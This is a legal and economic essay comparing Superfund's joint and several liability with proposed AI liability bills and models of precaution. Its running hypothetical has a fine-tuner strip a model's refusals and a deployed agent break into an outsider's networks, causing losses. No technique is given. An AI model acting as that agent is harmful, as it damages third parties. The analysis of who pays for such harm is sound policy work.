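*No Way Out?*, an article from around 1990 on companies that refuse to settle, found that most courts accepted this result. The government favoured it because it gave reluctant companies a strong reason to settle, even on terms they justifiably thought unfair. Two courts had disagreed and made companies that refused to settle liable only for their fair share.

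EPA can also accept less from a party that cannot afford its share. Since 2002 the statute has required the agency to consider whether a company could pay and still maintain its basic operations. The company must disclose its financial records and normally has to give up its own contribution claims. As with any other discount, the remaining parties may have to cover the difference.

### Who pays when nobody can

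If EPA cannot find any liable party, or none can pay, the money comes from the trust fund that gave Superfund its name. The costs the government covers this way are called "orphan shares". The fund can pay for long-term cleanup only at sites on EPA's National Priorities List of the worst contamination. The state where the site is must agree to pay 10 percent of the cost, or at least half if the state or one of its local governments ran the site.

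Taxes on petroleum, chemical ingredients and corporate income originally supplied most of Superfund's money. They expired at the end of 1995, and general tax revenue gradually took their place, so the public paid for orphan shares that industry had once covered. Congress revived the chemical tax in 2021, at double the old rates, and the petroleum tax in 2022, at 16.4 cents a barrel. Supporters describe the taxes as insurance for the public against polluters that go bankrupt. Opponents say the taxes fall on companies that never polluted anything, and that polluters already pay to clean up most sites.

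The fund is a backstop to joint and several liability. If a site has one solvent liable party and four bankrupt ones, EPA can pursue the solvent party for the full cleanup cost without drawing on the fund. That party's best hope of paying less is to show that the harm is divisible.

### Burlington Northern: acres, years and chemicals

The leading case on divisibility is the Supreme Court's *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009). Brown & Bryant, a distributor of farm chemicals, opened on 3.8 acres in Arvin, California, in 1960 and expanded in 1975 onto an adjoining 0.9 acres owned by two railroads. Over 28 years it spilled pesticides during deliveries and while rinsing tanks, and the runoff drained towards a sump and pond that had no lining until 1979. Chemicals seeped into the groundwater and threatened a potential source of drinking water.

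Brown & Bryant was insolvent by 1989. EPA and the state of California had spent more than $8 million on the site by 1998, and the railroads had spent more than $3 million under an EPA order. The governments sued the railroads as owners of part of the site, and Shell as an arranger, because it had sold Brown & Bryant a pesticide called D-D.

After a six-week trial, the judge held both liable but found the harm divisible. He calculated the railroads' share from three facts about the site and a margin for error.

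| Step | Figure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The railroads' land as a share of the site | 19% | 19% |
| The 13-year lease as a share of the time the business ran | 45% | 8.6% |
| Share of the contamination needing cleanup that came from the two chemicals that mattered on the railroads' land | two-thirds | about 6% |
| Allowance for calculation errors | plus 50% | 9% |

He set Shell's share at 6 percent, using estimates of how much of its products had spilled.

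The appeals court agreed that the harm could in theory be divided but found too little evidence to do so. It reasoned that land area and length of lease did not reliably measure how much pollution the railroads' land had contributed. It held the railroads and Shell jointly and severally liable for the full $8 million bill. The railroads had previously been liable for $720,000.

The Supreme Court restored the railroads' 9 percent share. Most of the pollution was in the sump and pond, at the far end of the site from the railroads' land, and spills on that land had caused no more than a tenth of the contamination. The justices admitted that the two-thirds figure had weaker support than the rest. They called any error in that figure harmless because the 50 percent allowance had cancelled it out, and a calculation using only land area and time also gives about 9 percent.

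The government's best objection was that a party's share of the pollution can differ from its share of the cleanup cost. The trial judge never asked what the cleanup would have cost if the railroads' land had been the only source. If a small spill needs about the same wells and pumps as a large one, a party responsible for a tenth of the chemicals could be responsible for far more than a tenth of the cost. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, noted that the judge had devised the formula himself after both sides refused to help, so the government had never had a chance to rebut it. She would have sent the case back for that reason.

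### What the ruling did to indivisible harm

Superfund does not require joint and several liability in every case. In 1983 a federal judge in Ohio held in *Chem-Dyne* that Congress had left ordinary tort principles to determine when it applies. Under those principles, a defendant has to prove that the harm is divisible to avoid it. Other courts adopted this approach. In 1993 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed a finding of joint and several liability at a site where chromium waste had contaminated a local water supply.

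*Burlington Northern* therefore kept the legal test but allowed less exact evidence to meet it. A defendant can now get the harm divided using rough proxies and a margin for error, without records of every spill. But it still has to persuade a court that the proxies track the harm, and courts are often unconvinced. Federal appeals courts refused to divide the harm in 2013 in a case about a former fertiliser plant in South Carolina (*PCS Nitrogen v. Ashley II*), and in 2018 in a case about smelter waste in the Columbia River (*Pakootas v. Teck Cominco*).

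Dividing the harm has the same effect as several liability. Brown & Bryant could not pay, so the governments bore 91 percent of their costs, or about $7.3 million of the first $8 million. Ginsburg objected to relieving Shell of liability because the law is meant to charge those whose activities contributed to the pollution "rather than the taxpaying public".

Contribution looks similar to divisibility, but the Court carefully distinguished them. Divisibility depends only on evidence of what each party caused, while contribution lets a judge weigh fairness. A party that proves divisibility owes only its own share, so it doesn't need to recover the rest from anyone.

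The firms in the AI example would struggle to prove that the harm is divisible. Pollution from neighbouring plots adds up, so a court can use acreage and years to estimate how much each plot contributed. But no firm in the AI chain would have caused a smaller break-in alone, so a court applying the Superfund test would probably treat the $10 million as indivisible.

### Why Shell was not an arranger

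Shell had moved its distributors from drums to bulk tanks in the mid-1960s, and D-D leaked during the transfers from tanker trucks. Shell knew about the leaks, and in the late 1970s it began sending out safety manuals and offering discounts to distributors that improved their equipment. It later required an engineer's inspection. The trial judge found that Brown & Bryant remained "sloppy" despite these measures.

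The Supreme Court placed Shell between two easy cases. A company that pays someone to take away a useless chemical is an arranger, while one that sells a useful product does not become an arranger merely because the buyer later dumps it without the seller's knowledge. For cases in between, the Court relied on the ordinary meaning of "arrange", which implies a purpose. Shell would have been liable only if it had sold D-D intending that some of it be spilled. Knowing that some would spill was not enough, and Shell's safety efforts suggested that it meant to prevent spills. The ruling reduced Shell's share of the liability from 6 percent to zero.

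Ginsburg thought the question was close but would have held Shell liable. Shell had chosen bulk delivery because it was cheaper and had specified the transfer equipment, and spills occurred at every delivery for more than 20 years. In her view, Shell controlled the process that produced the leaks and did not merely know about them.

Developer A looks much like Shell. It supplies a useful product, knows that some users will strip out the model's refusals, and perhaps publishes advice against doing so. It has even less control than Shell had, since it does not specify how B should handle the model. Under the majority's reasoning, A would not be an arranger, so an AI statute that copied Superfund's four classes could miss developers unless it also named them as a class.

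### How Congress narrowed the net

The original law imposed liability on many people whom few would call polluters. Congress has never repealed joint and several liability, but it has repeatedly exempted particular groups.

| Year | Who gained protection | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Contractors hired to clean up a site | They did not cause a release through their own negligence |
| 1996 | Banks that hold or foreclose on a polluted property | They took no part in managing it before foreclosure |
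| 1999 | Those who sell or transport scrap for recycling | They took reasonable care to check that the recycler obeyed environmental law |
| 2002 | Those who sent less than 110 gallons of liquid or 200 pounds of solids | They sent it before April 2001 to a site on the National Priorities List |
| 2002 | Households, small businesses and small non-profits | They sent only ordinary rubbish to a site on that list |
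| 2002 | Buyers of land they know is polluted | They investigated it first, had no part in the pollution and take reasonable steps to contain it |
| 2018 | Tenants of polluted land | They meet the same conditions as buyers |

Several of these exemptions followed complaints that liability was discouraging useful work. Cleanup contractors feared that working on a site would make them liable as its operators. Lenders feared that foreclosing on a factory would make them liable as its owners, with a cleanup bill larger than the loan. Scrap dealers feared liability for what a recycler did with their metal, and property developers hesitated to buy old industrial land.

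Most of the exemptions have conditions. A buyer must hire a professional to investigate a site's history before the purchase, and must deal with any continuing leak afterwards. A scrap seller loses protection if it had reason to believe that the recycler would burn the material or was breaking environmental law. These conditions bring back some of the negligence standard that strict liability had removed, but only for the groups that Congress chose. When a party is exempt, the remaining parties may have to cover the cost under joint and several liability, and if none can pay, the fund does.

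Before 2002, EPA signed agreements with prospective buyers of contaminated land, capping their share of the cleanup costs and promising not to sue them for more. In 2002, Congress passed a law that gave buyers similar protection without the need to negotiate.

### Passive receivers of PFAS

EPA is now asking Congress to do the same for water utilities and landfills, which it calls passive receivers. They don't make PFAS, a large family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals common in non-stick coatings and firefighting foam, but they receive them in the water and rubbish that other people send. In April 2024 EPA designated two PFAS, PFOA and PFOS, as hazardous substances under Superfund. Operating a facility where these chemicals collect can be enough to make a utility or landfill liable.

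Under its *PFAS Enforcement Discretion and Settlement Policy Under CERCLA* (2024), EPA intends to concentrate on manufacturers, industrial users and federal facilities, and not to pursue farmers, municipal landfills, water utilities, municipal airports or local fire departments. The policy binds only EPA, so a chemical company facing a large bill could still sue a town's water utility for contribution. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *A Mixed Bag* warns that passive receivers may end up with similar liability to other parties.

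EPA has two partial remedies, both based on the settlement rules. It can settle with a passive receiver, which protects the receiver from other parties' contribution claims over whatever the settlement covers. It can also require a manufacturer to give up its right to sue passive receivers as a condition of the manufacturer's own settlement. Neither remedy helps a utility at a site where EPA is not involved.

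In September 2025, EPA announced that it would keep its designation of PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances (EPA, 2025). Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said that only new legislation could fully protect passive receivers. Bodine, a witness at a congressional hearing, pointed out that Congress has often turned EPA's enforcement policies into law that also binds private parties. The waste industry and the US Chamber of Commerce had sued to overturn the designation, arguing among other things that EPA's cost-benefit analysis was flawed. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge on 18 August 2026 (Quinn, 2026, *Judges reject waste sector challenge to EPA's PFAS hazardous designation*). Six days later, Westerling wrote in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's Hazardous Substance Designation For PFOA, PFOS* that water utilities' worries about liability remained unresolved.

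## Drafts of a Superfund-style rule for AI

Several writers have proposed applying some part of Superfund to AI. The most detailed proposal is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model state bill published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI systems. The Future of Life Institute (2024) had earlier recommended strict liability for developing the most advanced general-purpose systems, and joint and several liability for harm caused by a wider group of advanced systems.

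### What counts as a catastrophe

The ARCH Act would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity. Blasting is already in this legal category, so a firm that dynamites rock must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall even if it laid the charge carefully. Victims of AI harm would likewise not have to prove negligence or a defect. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's short summary of the bill, argues that frontier AI stays dangerous even with safeguards in place, and that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories.

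The rule applies only to catastrophic harm, which means any one of these:

- the death of 100 or more people;
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of another asset vital to the state;
- property damage of more than $1 billion over twelve months.

The outsider's $10 million loss is 1 percent of the property threshold, so the outsider would get nothing under the bill and would have to rely on ordinary law. The same loss could qualify under the infrastructure category, which has no dollar minimum, if the outsider ran a regional power grid and the attack caused long blackouts. It could also qualify as part of a larger total, because the bill adds up property damage over a year. The total must exceed $1 billion, so if copies of A's model destroyed $10 million of property at each of 101 companies, each company could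 presumably sue, but 100 companies would fall just short. The outsider's lost business might not count towards the total, because it is not damage to property.

### Who pays under the ARCH Act

Liability falls on "frontier AI developers", firms that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and that develop, maintain or control a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. The figure of 10²⁶ is in brackets, so a legislature could choose another. The institute's summary applies the threshold to the model, but the bill applies it to the firm. If A trained its published model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations but had trained another with 2 × 10²⁶, the bill would still cover A. A smaller company that published an equally dangerous model but had never carried out a training run above the threshold would owe nothing.

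The bill makes all frontier developers in the "chain of development" jointly and severally liable. The chain includes whoever trained the base model, whoever did material fine-tuning and whoever released the weights, but only if they are frontier developers themselves. B's ten hours of fine-tuning fall far short of making it one. The bill exempts deployers such as C, along with integrators, resellers, cloud providers, makers of tools, end users and universities. A cannot use the exemption by moving its deployment business into a subsidiary that it controls, because exempt parties must be independent of the developer.

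Suppose the agent destroys $2 billion of property instead of causing a $10 million loss, and A is a frontier developer. Under the bill, A owes the whole $2 billion and can seek contribution only from "other responsible developers", of which there are none. B and C owe nothing under the bill. They can still be sued for negligence or under product liability law, which the bill expressly preserves, and A might try to recover from C, if C was careless, under the state's general contribution law. The bill has no rule on whether A can do so.

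The institute exempts firms like B and C on the grounds that developers use their contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the model. That is a good reason to protect C from a flaw in A's training but a poor reason to protect B, which weakened the refusals on purpose and could have prevented the harm by leaving them alone. The exemption's practical downside is smaller than it looks, though, because B is judgment-proof.

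If B were a frontier developer too, a court would divide the $2 billion between A and B according to how much each firm's contribution to the model's abilities caused the harm, how much each contributed to the way the model was deployed, and how close each firm's actions were to the harm in time and function. Supplying the ability to break into networks would count against A, while acting later and removing the refusals would count against B. The bill does not list care among the factors, whereas under Superfund a company that handled its waste carefully can ask the judge for a smaller share. Under the ARCH Act, a developer would benefit from taking care almost entirely by having fewer catastrophes to pay for.

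### Open weights, contracts and insurance

Under a separate clause, a frontier developer that publishes a model's weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any deployment of the model, or of any model derived from it, within five years of release. Developers know that people remove refusals from published models, so A could hardly argue that B's change was unforeseeable.

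It is unclear how this clause fits with the general rule, which makes frontier developers liable for "all catastrophic harm" their models cause, with no five-year limit and no foreseeability test. If the clause adds to that rule, it adds little, since a firm that releases weights is already in the chain of development. If it replaces the rule, it works as a cap. A's liability would then end after five years, while a rival that kept its model behind an interface would remain liable indefinitely, even for harm nobody could have foreseen. The institute's summary presents the clause as an extra responsibility, so the institute probably did not intend a cap. A's lawyers would still argue for one, because courts tend to let a specific rule override a general one.

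The bill also voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the act. This stops A from using its licence to shift that liability to C. Read literally, the clause would also void A's insurance against that liability, because an insurer is not a frontier developer and a liability policy is a contract to indemnify. The institute says it is targeting contracts with small downstream firms, and a court might read the clause that way, but a legislature would do better to add an exception for insurance. Superfund has an exception that lets companies insure and indemnify each other, although no such agreement releases anyone from liability to the government.

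### How close the ARCH Act is to Superfund

The ARCH Act shares strict liability and joint and several liability with Superfund. On most other points the two differ.

| | Superfund | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Owners, operators, arrangers and transporters, large or small, unless exempt | Frontier developers only |
| Trigger | A release or threatened release of a hazardous substance that leads to cleanup costs | Catastrophic harm that has already happened |
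| Who collects | Governments, and private parties that paid for cleanup | Anyone who suffered the harm; the state can also seek penalties |
| Defences | Act of God, act of war, or a third party as sole cause | None listed; a developer can dispute causation and, for open weights, foreseeability |
| Division among liable parties | Whatever factors the court thinks fair, often including care | Causal contribution and closeness to the harm |
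| Limiting one's share | A defendant can prove that the harm is divisible | No provision |
| Unpaid shares | Other liable parties, then the trust fund | Other frontier developers in the chain; if there are none, the victims |

The ARCH Act differs from Superfund most in who is liable. Superfund's rule of joint and several liability matters because a polluted site usually has many liable parties, while the ARCH Act would usually leave one. The rule would matter under the Act only when one frontier developer had built on another's model, as when a large laboratory fine-tunes a rival's open weights. In the ordinary chain of a large developer, a small fine-tuner and a deployer, the bill amounts to strict liability for the developer. That is closer to the law on explosives, the institute's own comparison, and closer still to the nuclear industry's practice of placing liability on one party, except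 that victims could still sue the fine-tuner and the deployer under ordinary law.

The lack of a fund matters more here than it would at a typical polluted site, because the bill covers only very large losses. If A had assets of $1.5 billion, victims of the $2 billion attack would have to seek the remaining $500 million from C under ordinary law.

### A second bill that reaches fine-tuners and deployers

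The Future of Life Institute published a companion text, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), at the same time. It would treat frontier models as products, and a frontier developer, a distributor and a deployer could all be jointly and severally liable if a defective model caused harm. It sets no minimum loss, so the outsider could use it to claim its $10 million. The act would cover both B and C, and potentially a website that hosts the weights, because its definition of a distributor includes hosting.

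Unlike the ARCH Act, the bill would require the outsider to prove that A's model was defective, but it makes this easier in two ways. First, a court must consider, among other factors, whether the model's refusals were reasonably robust against removal through fine-tuning. Second, although a developer escapes liability if someone else substantially altered the model, a change does not count as a substantial alteration if the developer knew, or should have known, that the release would make it possible. A would have the burden of proof on this point. The exception would therefore almost never protect a developer that publishes its model's weights.

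If the court found a defect and held all three firms responsible in equal shares, the outsider could collect $10 million from A, and A could claim $5 million from C. This is much closer to how Superfund works. However, the bill makes each firm liable "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, and A could argue that these words limit its liability to its own third. If the court agreed, the rule would become several liability and the outsider would bear B's share.

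Federal proposals differ on the same question. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, recommends that Congress make firms jointly and severally liable for harms involving AI systems and consider limiting powerful developers' use of indemnity clauses. The AI LEAD Act would count B as a developer because its definition includes anyone who substantially modifies a product, as the Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it. Under the same act, a deployer such as C could ask the court to dismiss the case against it if the developer is available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI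 developers.

### Aguirre's default rule and its safe harbours

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, set out a broader rule before the institute drafted its bills. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that companies should not build general AI systems that outperform people and act on their own, because nobody will be able to control them. Liability is one of four measures he proposes, alongside accounting for computing power, hard caps on its use, and regulation that gets stricter with risk.

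His default is strict, joint and several liability for any harm, with no threshold, from training or operating a system that is highly general, highly capable and autonomous. Because the rule covers operating as well as training, C would be liable along with A and B, and the outsider could collect its $10 million from any of them that could pay. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties for the worst cases.

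A firm returns to ordinary negligence law if its system fits one of several safe harbours:

- its computing power is below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, which at his suggested cap means at most 10²⁶ operations for training;
- it is weak, roughly meaning below expert level at its intended tasks;
- it is narrow, with a fixed and limited set of tasks;
- it is passive, with very little ability to act or carry out long tasks without a person directly involved;
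- its developer can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable, or show that the expected harm is negligible.

A developer would only have to supply credible estimates for the computing threshold. For the rest, it would prepare a written safety case, which a government agency or an agency-approved auditor would accept or reject. The scheme therefore depends on a competent regulator.

Two details of Aguirre's proposal suit open-weight chains better than the tests in existing law. First, it counts a fine-tuned model's computation as the original training plus the fine-tuning. If A used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, B's version also counts as about 2 × 10²⁶, so B cannot call its model small because the fine-tuning took only ten hours. Second, a model counts as passive only if it would stay passive after modest modification, so A could not claim the safe harbour for a model that merely answers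 questions if C could easily turn it into an agent.

The disadvantage is that a small deployer would bear the same joint liability as the company that trained the model. If A were bankrupt, C could owe the whole loss for a flaw it had no means of finding. Aguirre would accept some of this, since he wants the rule to push companies towards narrower and more controllable systems.

### Hilbert's account of Superfund

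In a paper published in *PNAS* at the end of October 2026, Hilbert names Superfund as a working model for AI supply chains. He is a professor at the University of California, Davis, and has testified as an expert in litigation over social media algorithms and AI. He is concerned that victims struggle to prove how much each firm in a chain contributed to the harm. Citing the statute and *Burlington Northern*, he writes that under Superfund each contributing party is "liable for its share" and has the burden of showing otherwise.

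He is right about the burden of proof but wrong about the starting point. A defendant owes the full cost unless it proves that the harm is divisible, as the railroads did in *Burlington Northern*, in which case it owes only its share. His description may come from that ruling.

The outsider bears B's share under Hilbert's version, while A and C bear it under the actual rule. Elsewhere in the paper, Hilbert accepts joint and several liability where several firms' choices produced a harm that nobody can cleanly separate, as in the outsider's case. So his general argument supports the actual Superfund rule better than his summary of that rule does.

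Hilbert's version could still be useful as a separate proposal. A court would presume that each firm owed some share, and a firm would have to produce evidence from its own records to reduce its share. This would spare victims the hardest part of the case, but the rule would need a way to set the starting shares, which Hilbert does not supply. He also mentions pooled schemes, such as the US vaccine injury fund, which is financed by a tax on each dose. About 60 percent of the fund's awards come through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury.

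### Putting the firm that adapts the model first

An older European proposal reached nearly the opposite result from the ARCH Act. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023), by four academics in law, economics and management, argued that the draft EU AI Act relied too much on rules set in advance and should rely more on liability. It assigned liability according to whether the system is deployed once or keeps being updated, and whether the problem comes from outside events or from people trying to manipulate the system.

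Their example of a system deployed once is a camera that reads number plates at a car park. The developer is responsible for an update if the country changes its plates, and the car park's operator is responsible if a driver uses a fake plate. A chatbot that learns from its users is different, because both the developer and the deployer affect how easily people can manipulate it. They proposed joint liability only in this case. They argued that the firm in contact with the user may be unable to correct the model, and that shared liability would push both firms to cooperate. The developer could not pass the duty down the chain by contract.

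For open models, they would place liability first on the deployer that adapts the model for a purpose. They worried that a heavy burden on developers would favour large firms and slow down new uses, and thought open communities could be good at finding and fixing flaws. In the example, B adapted the model but has no money, so the outsider would have to argue that C also adapted it by connecting it to tools. The proposal was written when few people were running open models as agents, and it does not cover a fine-tuner that removes safeguards and goes bankrupt.

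### A fund, or rivals who pay

Other proposals borrow from the part of Superfund that pays when the responsible party cannot. *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) proposes that AI companies reimburse states for public costs. The proposal is modelled on Vermont's Climate Superfund Act, which requires each company responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions to pay a proportional share of the state's costs from climate change.

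If AI contributed to a rise in cyberattacks, the developers would pay part of what the state spent on recovery. For example, if a state spent $50 million and attributed a tenth of the attacks to one developer's models, that developer would pay $5 million. Frazier would also charge large companies that replace workers with AI for some of the cost of supporting and retraining them. He argues that these companies know they are imposing costs on the public and could choose to move more slowly.

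Despite the name, this is several liability, and the money goes to the state, so the outsider would receive nothing directly. The proposal also depends on a calculation that nobody has done. Frazier admits that tracing attacks to AI is "a big assumption", but thinks that dividing the costs would be easier because a few companies dominate the market. He notes that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accounted for 45 foundation models, and that some of their products had more than 100 million monthly users. But popularity is a poor measure of blame for cyberattacks, because a chatbot that millions of people use for homework may contribute less to them than a little-known downloadable model with its refusals removed.

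In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes making rival developers pay instead. Under this shared residual liability, if a frontier firm causes a catastrophe and cannot cover the damages, the other frontier firms must together pay the excess. The rule is modeled on state guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay claims owed by one that has failed. If a disaster cost $100 billion and the firm responsible could pay $40 billion, its rivals would owe the other $60 billion. Three rivals rated at 50, 30 and 20 percent of the remaining risk would pay $30 billion, $18 billion and $12 billion.

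Friedman notes that every company is judgment-proof against a large enough disaster, and cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Residual liability would give every rival a reason to watch the firm that might cause a disaster, though it would not change what that firm itself stands to lose. He expects the firms to respond by insuring each other, as large American law firms already do, or by sharing safety techniques. He also thinks this would weaken the race between laboratories, since each would have to pay for its rivals' carelessness, and that companies would spot problems sooner than regulators.

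This goes further than Superfund's liability rule, which covers only parties with some connection to the site. It is more like the taxes that fill the trust fund, and it is open to the same complaint, that companies pay for harm they had no part in. To set each firm's share, Friedman suggests estimating its riskiness from figures such as its computing power and AI revenue, much as the US agency that insures bank deposits sets banks' fees by formula. If those were the only inputs, firms would still have reason to watch each other, but a developer that tested its models thoroughly would pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

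The scheme could work alongside the ARCH Act, since Friedman designed it to supplement whatever rule decides who is initially liable. In the $2 billion attack, A's rivals would pay the $500 million that A could not. The scheme would not help with the original $10 million loss, because that loss is not a catastrophe and B, the firm that cannot pay, is not a frontier developer.

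## Economic models of care

All the proposals for AI assume that a firm that must pay for accidents will take more care to prevent them. Economic models show when that is true. A firm's incentive depends on how much its precautions reduce what it expects to pay, so two rules that fully compensate the outsider can still lead firms to behave very differently.

### The example with numbers

Suppose the agent has a 20 percent chance of wrecking the outsider's systems, at a cost of $10 million, so the expected harm is $2 million. Each firm has one precaution available: A can harden the refusals, B can leave in place the refusals its customers do not need removed, and C can block outside networks. Each precaution costs $0.3 million and cuts the chance of an accident by 5 percentage points, whatever the other firms do. Each precaution therefore reduces expected harm by $0.5 million, which is more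 than it costs.

| Firms that take care | Chance of accident | Expected harm ($m) | Cost of care ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| One | 15% | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Two | 10% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| All three | 5% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The developer, the fine-tuner and the deployer should all take care. Care is a yes-or-no choice here, as it is in *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* (1998), while most models let a firm choose any amount. The yes-or-no version is easier to follow and gives the same main results.

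### Strict liability split three ways

Suppose the firms are strictly liable in equal shares of $3.33 million and all of them can pay. If A spends $0.3 million on the precaution, its chance of owing that share falls by 5 percentage points, which lowers its expected liability by about $0.17 million. That is less than the precaution costs, so A does nothing. The other $0.33 million of expected savings would have gone to B and C. They face the same costs and savings and also do nothing, so the chance of an accident stays at 20 percent and each firm expects to pay $0.67 million.

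All three firms would be better off if they all took care. Each would spend $0.3 million on precautions and expect to pay $0.17 million in damages, for a total of $0.47 million. But if B and C take care, A can skip its precaution and expect to pay only a third of $1 million, or $0.33 million, which saves it $0.13 million. The same is true of B and C, so an informal promise to take care will not last.

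Joint and several liability does not help if everyone is solvent and the firms split the loss equally through contribution. The outsider may collect all $10 million from A, but A then recovers two thirds of it from B and C and again bears $3.33 million.

Economists call this the dilution of incentives. Bengt Holmström proved a general version in a 1982 paper on moral hazard in teams. He considered a group that divides all of a joint result among its members, when nobody can observe how much effort each member made. No division gives every member enough reason to make the right effort, because each bears the full burden of its own effort but receives only part of the benefit. Holmström was writing about output, but the same reasoning applies to a shared loss.

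His proof depends on both conditions, so breaking either one can restore incentives. One option is to make the payments add up to more than the loss. Justia's *Injury and Accident Law* notes that strict liability could work if each party faced 100 percent of the damages. A, B and C would then each save the full $0.5 million by acting. But the firms would pay $30 million for an accident that caused a $10 million loss. If the outsider kept all of that, it would profit from being attacked, so the extra $20 million would have to go to someone else, such as the state.

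The other option is to find out who took care and charge them less.

### Negligence

Under negligence, a firm that takes care owes nothing. Suppose the court knows about the three precautions and treats a firm that skipped its own as careless. Then A does best to take care, at a cost of $0.3 million, whatever B and C do. If only A is careless, the chance of an accident is 10 percent and A alone is liable, so it expects to pay $1 million. If one other firm is careless too, A expects to pay half of $1.5 million, or $0.75 million. If all three are careless, A expects to pay a third of $2 million, or $0.67 million.

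Negligence works better than strict liability here because it gives A a stronger incentive to take care. Under strict liability, a precaution cuts A's expected damages from $0.67 million to $0.5 million if nobody else acts, whereas under negligence it cuts them to zero.

William Landes and Richard Posner argued in 1980 that contribution matters little for care under negligence, because if the rule works, no firm is careless and so no firm has a contribution claim against another. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998) show in *Joint Tortfeasors* that two solvent firms will both meet the standard of care under joint and several liability, and that no other outcome is stable. Their proof assumes that courts set the standard at the socially best level, that the victim sues both firms in one case, and that nobody settles.

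In their model, several liability weakens this result. They count only the extra loss that carelessness causes and assign part of it to the careful firm, which does not have to pay. In the example, A's carelessness causes an extra loss of $0.5 million. If A owes only a third of that, or $0.17 million, skipping the precaution is cheaper. A court can avoid this by dividing the loss only among firms at fault, so that a lone careless firm owes all of it.

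### When some of the firms cannot pay

Joint and several liability affects care once a firm is insolvent. The table shows how much A saves by taking its $0.3 million precaution under strict liability.

| Who can pay | Rule | A's share of the loss ($m) | A's saving from care ($m) | Does A act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Either rule | 3.33 | 0.17 | No |
| A and C | Several | 3.33 | 0.17 | No |
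| A and C | Joint and several | 5 | 0.25 | No |
| Only A | Several | 3.33 | 0.17 | No |
| Only A | Joint and several | 10 | 0.50 | Yes |

If only A can pay, joint and several liability makes it bear the whole loss, so it gets the whole benefit of its own care. A takes the precaution, which lowers the chance of an accident from 20 to 15 percent, but B and C still do nothing because they have nothing to lose. In the original example, where only B is bankrupt, A and C each bear $5 million, which is still too little to make either of them act. If the precaution cost $0.2 million instead, both would act under joint and several liability and neither would under several liability.

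So far we have assumed that A can pay whatever it owes. Steven Shavell analysed what happens when a defendant cannot in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose A owes the whole loss but has only $4 million, and no one else can pay anything. Under strict liability, the precaution saves A an average of $0.2 million (5 percent of $4 million), so A does not take it. Under negligence, carelessness exposes A to a 20 percent chance of losing $4 million, an average loss of $0.8 million, so A takes care.

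In this example, A needs more than $6 million in assets before strict liability leads it to take the precaution, but only $1.5 million before negligence does. Shavell found more generally that strict liability starts to fail as soon as the possible loss exceeds the firm's assets, while negligence keeps working until the assets are a good deal smaller than the loss. Neither rule leads a firm as poor as B to take the precaution, because with $1 million in assets its expected liability is at most $0.2 million.

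### How a bankrupt partner can make things worse

Joint and several liability can also reduce care. Kornhauser and Revesz show this with two firms that dump waste at the same landfill, where each extra load does more damage than the last. In a simplified example with invented figures, firm B has no money and dumps two loads. Firm A has $4 million and also dumps two loads, unless it spends $1 million on care and dumps only one. Cleanup costs $6 million for three loads and $10 million for four, so A should be careful. But because B cannot pay, A is liable for the whole cleanup. Either bill would take all of A's money, so A gains nothing by spending on care.

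Under joint and several liability, A owes $6 million if it is careful and $10 million if it is careless. It loses its $4 million either way, so it saves nothing by being careful. Under several liability, A owes a third of $6 million, or $2 million, if it is careful. If it is careless, it owes half of $10 million and loses its $4 million. Care then saves A $2 million and costs $1 million, so A is careful. Kornhauser and Revesz call the result under joint and several liability a "domino" effect, because one firm's insolvency makes another act as if it were insolvent too.

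The ranking reverses if A is rich. Suppose A has $20 million and care costs $3.5 million. Care saves A $4 million under joint and several liability but $3 million under several liability, so A takes care only under the first rule. Kornhauser and Revesz therefore conclude that neither rule is always better when firms have limited assets. They assume that firms cannot hide or move their assets before they have to pay damages. They also note that the domino effect disappears in a model where one firm's chance of insolvency does not depend on the other's.

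The domino effect depends on care changing the size of the loss. In the AI example, care changes only the chance of a loss, so making A liable for more never makes A less careful. But some real precautions limit the size of the loss, such as C capping how many machines the agent can reach so that a break-in does less damage. If C is poor and also owes B's share, it might not set the cap.

Tietenberg (1989), in *Indivisible toxic torts*, also studied joint and several liability for hazardous waste. His model and Kornhauser and Revesz's take the group of firms as given. In a model chain, C chooses whose model to license, and a firm that expects to pay its partner's share has a reason to choose a partner with money.

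### Charging careless firms more

Contribution can restore the diluted incentive to take care if each firm's share of the loss depends on its care. For example, the outsider could still collect the full loss from any firm without proving fault, and the firms would then divide it among those that skipped their precautions. Careful firms would bear the loss only if every firm was careful or no careless firm could pay.

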